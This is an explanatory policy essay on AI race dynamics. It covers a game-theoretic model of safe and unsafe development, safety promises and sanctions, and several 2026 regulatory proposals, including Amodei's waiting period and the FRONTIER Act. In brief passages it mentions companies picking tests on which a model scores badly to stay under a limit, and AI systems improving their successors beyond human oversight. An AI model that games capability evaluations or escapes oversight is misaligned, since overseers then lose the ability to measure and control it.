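In the model, two teams race to finish a project. At each step, a safe team pays a cost of 1 and advances at speed 1. An unsafe team pays nothing and advances at speed *s*, for example 1.5. The teams earn a little along the way, but nearly all the reward is a prize of 10,000 for finishing first, which they split if they finish together. An unsafe team loses everything with probability *r*.

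Leaving out the small payments, two unsafe teams finish *s* times as fast as two safe ones but keep the prize only if there is no disaster. Together they do better than two safe teams if:

*s* × (1 − *r*) > 1

When *s* is 1.5, this holds for any risk below 33%. But teams go on being unsafe at much higher risks. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and none against an unsafe one. An unsafe team that avoids disaster gets all of it against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and gets it faster. If both kinds of rival are equally likely, being safe is the better strategy only when:

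3 × *s* × (1 − *r*) < 1

With the same speed, that requires a risk above 78%. The model therefore has three zones:

| Risk of disaster | Best for the two teams together | What teams do if nobody punishes them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most. In the model, punishment slows a team down. For example, a strong sanction cuts an unsafe team's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, which is half the speed of a safe team.

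Punishing every unsafe team worked poorly in two ways. When punishment hurt the target a lot and the punisher little, teams acted safely across much of the low-risk zone, where they would have done better by taking the risk. When punishing a rival also hurt the punisher a lot, unsafe behaviour stayed common in much of the middle zone, where it did the most damage. A regulator could avoid both problems by matching the punishment to the risk, but early in a technology's life nobody knows the risk well enough to do that.

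The researchers then let teams promise to be safe before the race. The promise took effect only if both teams made it, and only a team that broke it faced punishment. This produced roughly the right behaviour in all three zones. When the risk was low, most teams openly refused to promise and took the risk. In the lower part of the middle zone, the most common strategy was to promise, keep the promise and punish rivals that broke theirs. At higher risks, most teams were safe without promising. Results were similar when an outside institution punished the teams instead.

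In this model, a team that promises is careful only when its rival has promised too, so a rival gains no head start by refusing. This corresponds to the "low exposure" that Askell and colleagues list among their conditions for cooperation. However, Han and colleagues found similar levels of safety when teams that promised were careful whether or not their rivals had promised.

The model's main weakness is that it counts only the racing teams' winnings and ignores the harm a disaster would do to the public. At a 20% risk, two unsafe teams together earn 1.2 times as much as two safe ones. But if a disaster also caused outsiders a loss greater than two-thirds of the prize, safe development would be better even in this low-risk zone. For an AI model that could help with a biological weapon, the loss to outsiders could be many times the prize, so letting a company opt out of safety is much harder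 to defend.

The model also relies on someone noticing broken promises. As the number of teams grows beyond two, the range of conditions under which teams are safe without sanctions shrinks and eventually disappears.

The result is still useful for judging company guidelines. In the model, promises worked when companies made them voluntarily but were penalized for breaking them, and the Seoul commitments and the White House accord have no such penalty. Short and Toffel's evidence from American factories, where promises worked better under close inspection, supports this. The EU's code of practice goes further than the model, because a company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act.

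### Prior approval and agreements between rivals

Han and colleagues contrast AI with vaccines. A company can profit from a vaccine only after showing regulators that it is safe, whereas the winner of an AI race can usually deploy its model without prior approval. If AI models needed approval too, a company that rushed its tests couldn't sell its model until it had done them properly.

A regulator can also create a head start by approving one company's model before its rival's. In the example, a three-month lead is worth 20. Each company would then have a reason to spend money on influencing the regulator instead of on safety, which is how delay can lead to capture. Publishing the criteria and waiting times would help. So would a firm deadline for every decision, but the record of American drug approvals suggests that deadlines can lead to hurried reviews.

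Companies could also agree among themselves to wait. In the example, each company would be 4.5 better off under a contract that required both to test for three months and set damages above 15.5 for breaking it. Companies might sign it without government pressure.

Competition law can make it hard for AI developers to agree to be cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, but warned that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. American law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a safety motive is not always a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that such bidding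 would lead to unsafe work, but the court would not accept that competition itself was the problem. Rivals can still write safety standards together, but agreeing to hold back products carries much more legal risk.

There are good reasons for this suspicion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had used technical meetings to agree with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

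AI developers could do something similar. In the example, the two companies together gain 9 by agreeing to test for longer. If they also agreed to raise prices until the market was worth 120 instead of 100, they would gain another 20 at their customers' expense. Once they had permission to meet, they would have more to gain from fixing prices than from testing for longer. An exemption should therefore cover only safety measures and release dates, expire unless officials renew it, and require an official to approve each agreement.

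Elon Musk has suggested that leading American and Chinese developers test one another's models before release. The testers would be highly competent, but each company would also learn how capable its rivals' next models were. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, such knowledge leads close competitors to take fewer precautions. Independent testers could run the same checks without passing the results on to rivals.

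### Hassabis's standards body

The heads of three rival developers published plans for regulation in the summer of 2026. According to *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single US-led body to set standards and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. They disagreed about how much power the government should have.

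Hassabis wants the body to resemble FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body that would test models before deployment.

FINRA has power over brokers because most of them can't legally do business without joining. An AI body with voluntary membership would lack this power. If one company joined and waited while its rival stayed out and rushed, the member would get 29.5 and the rival 65. The body would also need some way to act on a failed test. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testing could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies had to fix the problems it found.

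Congress has not made membership of any such body compulsory. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. The call sets out a principle but does not include a design for a regulator.

### Altman's shared limits

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. In a 30 November memo described by VandeHei and Allen, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman go further, arguing for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each threshold.

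If the limits applied to everyone, no company could gain a head start by crossing a threshold unprepared. But it is hard to tell whether a model has crossed one. Anthropic struggled to do this even for much narrower thresholds, such as the ability to help with biological weapons. A company close to a limit would also have a reason to choose tests on which its model did badly. The memo is a proposal, so nothing yet obliges OpenAI or anyone else to stop at a threshold.

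In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but a fixed cap would restrict companies less as their methods became more efficient.

### Amodei's plan and the 60 to 90 day wait

Amodei wants an agency that can block a release. Constantin compares this agency to the Federal Aviation Administration. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened slow political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. An agency might respond faster than a legislature.

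His November outline would require companies to assess risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and evaluators inside each company would check its safety practices. The government could block a model's training and internal use as well as its release, under a defined procedure meant to prevent arbitrary decisions.

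The outline also includes a waiting period. According to the passage that Lifland quotes, for perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much stronger frontier model, a company could not use it to make its future models more capable. As written, the company could still sell the model to the public during that time, use it for safety research, and continue developing its next model with older ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

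The wait is meant to prevent AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can keep up. It therefore reduces a company's head start in research but doesn't stop the company from rushing a product to market. Only the testing requirements and the power to block releases would do that.

Forecasts suggest that the wait would help only modestly:

| Length of wait | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that automates nearly all office work | Delay to superintelligence |
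|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months, for a wait of 60 to 90 days | 126 days |

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so the two sets of estimates aren't independent. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the one they are waiting for. In September, Amodei hoped that slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two".

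Lifland generously assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only a model with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making several small improvements instead of a large one. It is also unclear whether a company catching up would have to wait. If not, the leader would lose some of its lead whenever it complied, which would reduce the risk of monopoly but make the rule less attractive to the leader. Outsiders can't see how a company uses its models internally, so the rule would depend heavily on the embedded evaluators.

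Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumes six generations of models for illustration, which would bring the total wait to 84 days.

*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this delay very substantial, given that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, it would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continued in the meantime, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A delay can therefore hurt a company's competitive position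 and still do little to slow AI as a whole. This is a good reason to apply such delays to every developer, as Amodei proposes in an outline that has not yet become a bill.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI backs it. The Act keeps the basic approach of the state laws but tries to fix the problem of weak frameworks. A new Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for the frameworks and review those requirements every year.

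The bill's requirements increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would have to publish a report by the day it deployed a new model. Developers that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also need a framework and an annual audit. The strictest rules would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and more than $10 billion in spending.

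The largest developers would have to hire a licensed verification organisation. Unlike Illinois's auditors, its staff would judge whether the company's precautions, including those for internal use, were adequate, not only whether the company had followed its own framework. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the company at the same time. The company therefore couldn't remove criticism before officials saw it, which Anthropic could have done with METR's early reviews.

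The bill defines adequate precautions as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under this definition, as in Han and colleagues' work, some risks are worth taking. But estimating the benefits and the risk involves a lot of guesswork, and a company could justify a great deal of danger by promising to cure diseases.

The bill also doesn't require the company to carry out the verifier's recommendations, though later regulations could. After the verifier reports, the company has 14 days to explain how it will respond to the recommendations, and the verifier then gives an opinion on that response. Bogen's warning about checkbox exercises applies here too.

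The bill's version of a safe harbour protects verifiers rather than developers. Nobody could sue a licensed verifier over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Perhaps few organisations would accept the work without some protection, but this much would leave the risk of losing its licence as a verifier's main reason to be careful.

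The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would address several complaints about the June order against Anthropic, because the affected company would get written reasons and could demand a hearing, and the government would have to publish any final order. Breaking an order would carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day for each violation, or as much as $1.55 billion after 155 days, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

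But a provisional order could last 45 days, and until a final order replaced it, courts could hear only constitutional challenges to it. The June order lasted 18 days, so a company in Anthropic's position could lose its model for just as long without a judge considering the evidence. The bill would make this procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of *imminent catastrophic risk*. Officials who gave a different reason, such as ordinary export policy, might still avoid the procedure.

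The bill is clearly stronger than California's law in one respect. It would require developers to report any loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk. In the announcement from Congressman Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for setting uniform standards instead of a "fifty-state patchwork". Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. The ban covers "new" obligations, so it is somewhat unclear whether it would affect laws already in force. States could still use general laws that don't target AI developers, such as the ones California cites in its lawsuit against OpenAI.

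The bill does less about the head start. It requires neither a waiting period nor approval, so a company could test a model for a week, then publish its report and release the model on the same day. The minimum requirements for frameworks could perhaps include a testing period, which would bring the bill much closer to the rule that works best in the two-company example.

The FRONTIER Act's immediate prospects are poor. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and VandeHei and Allen reported on 2 December that the developers' appeals since September had produced no new laws. If the bill hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.
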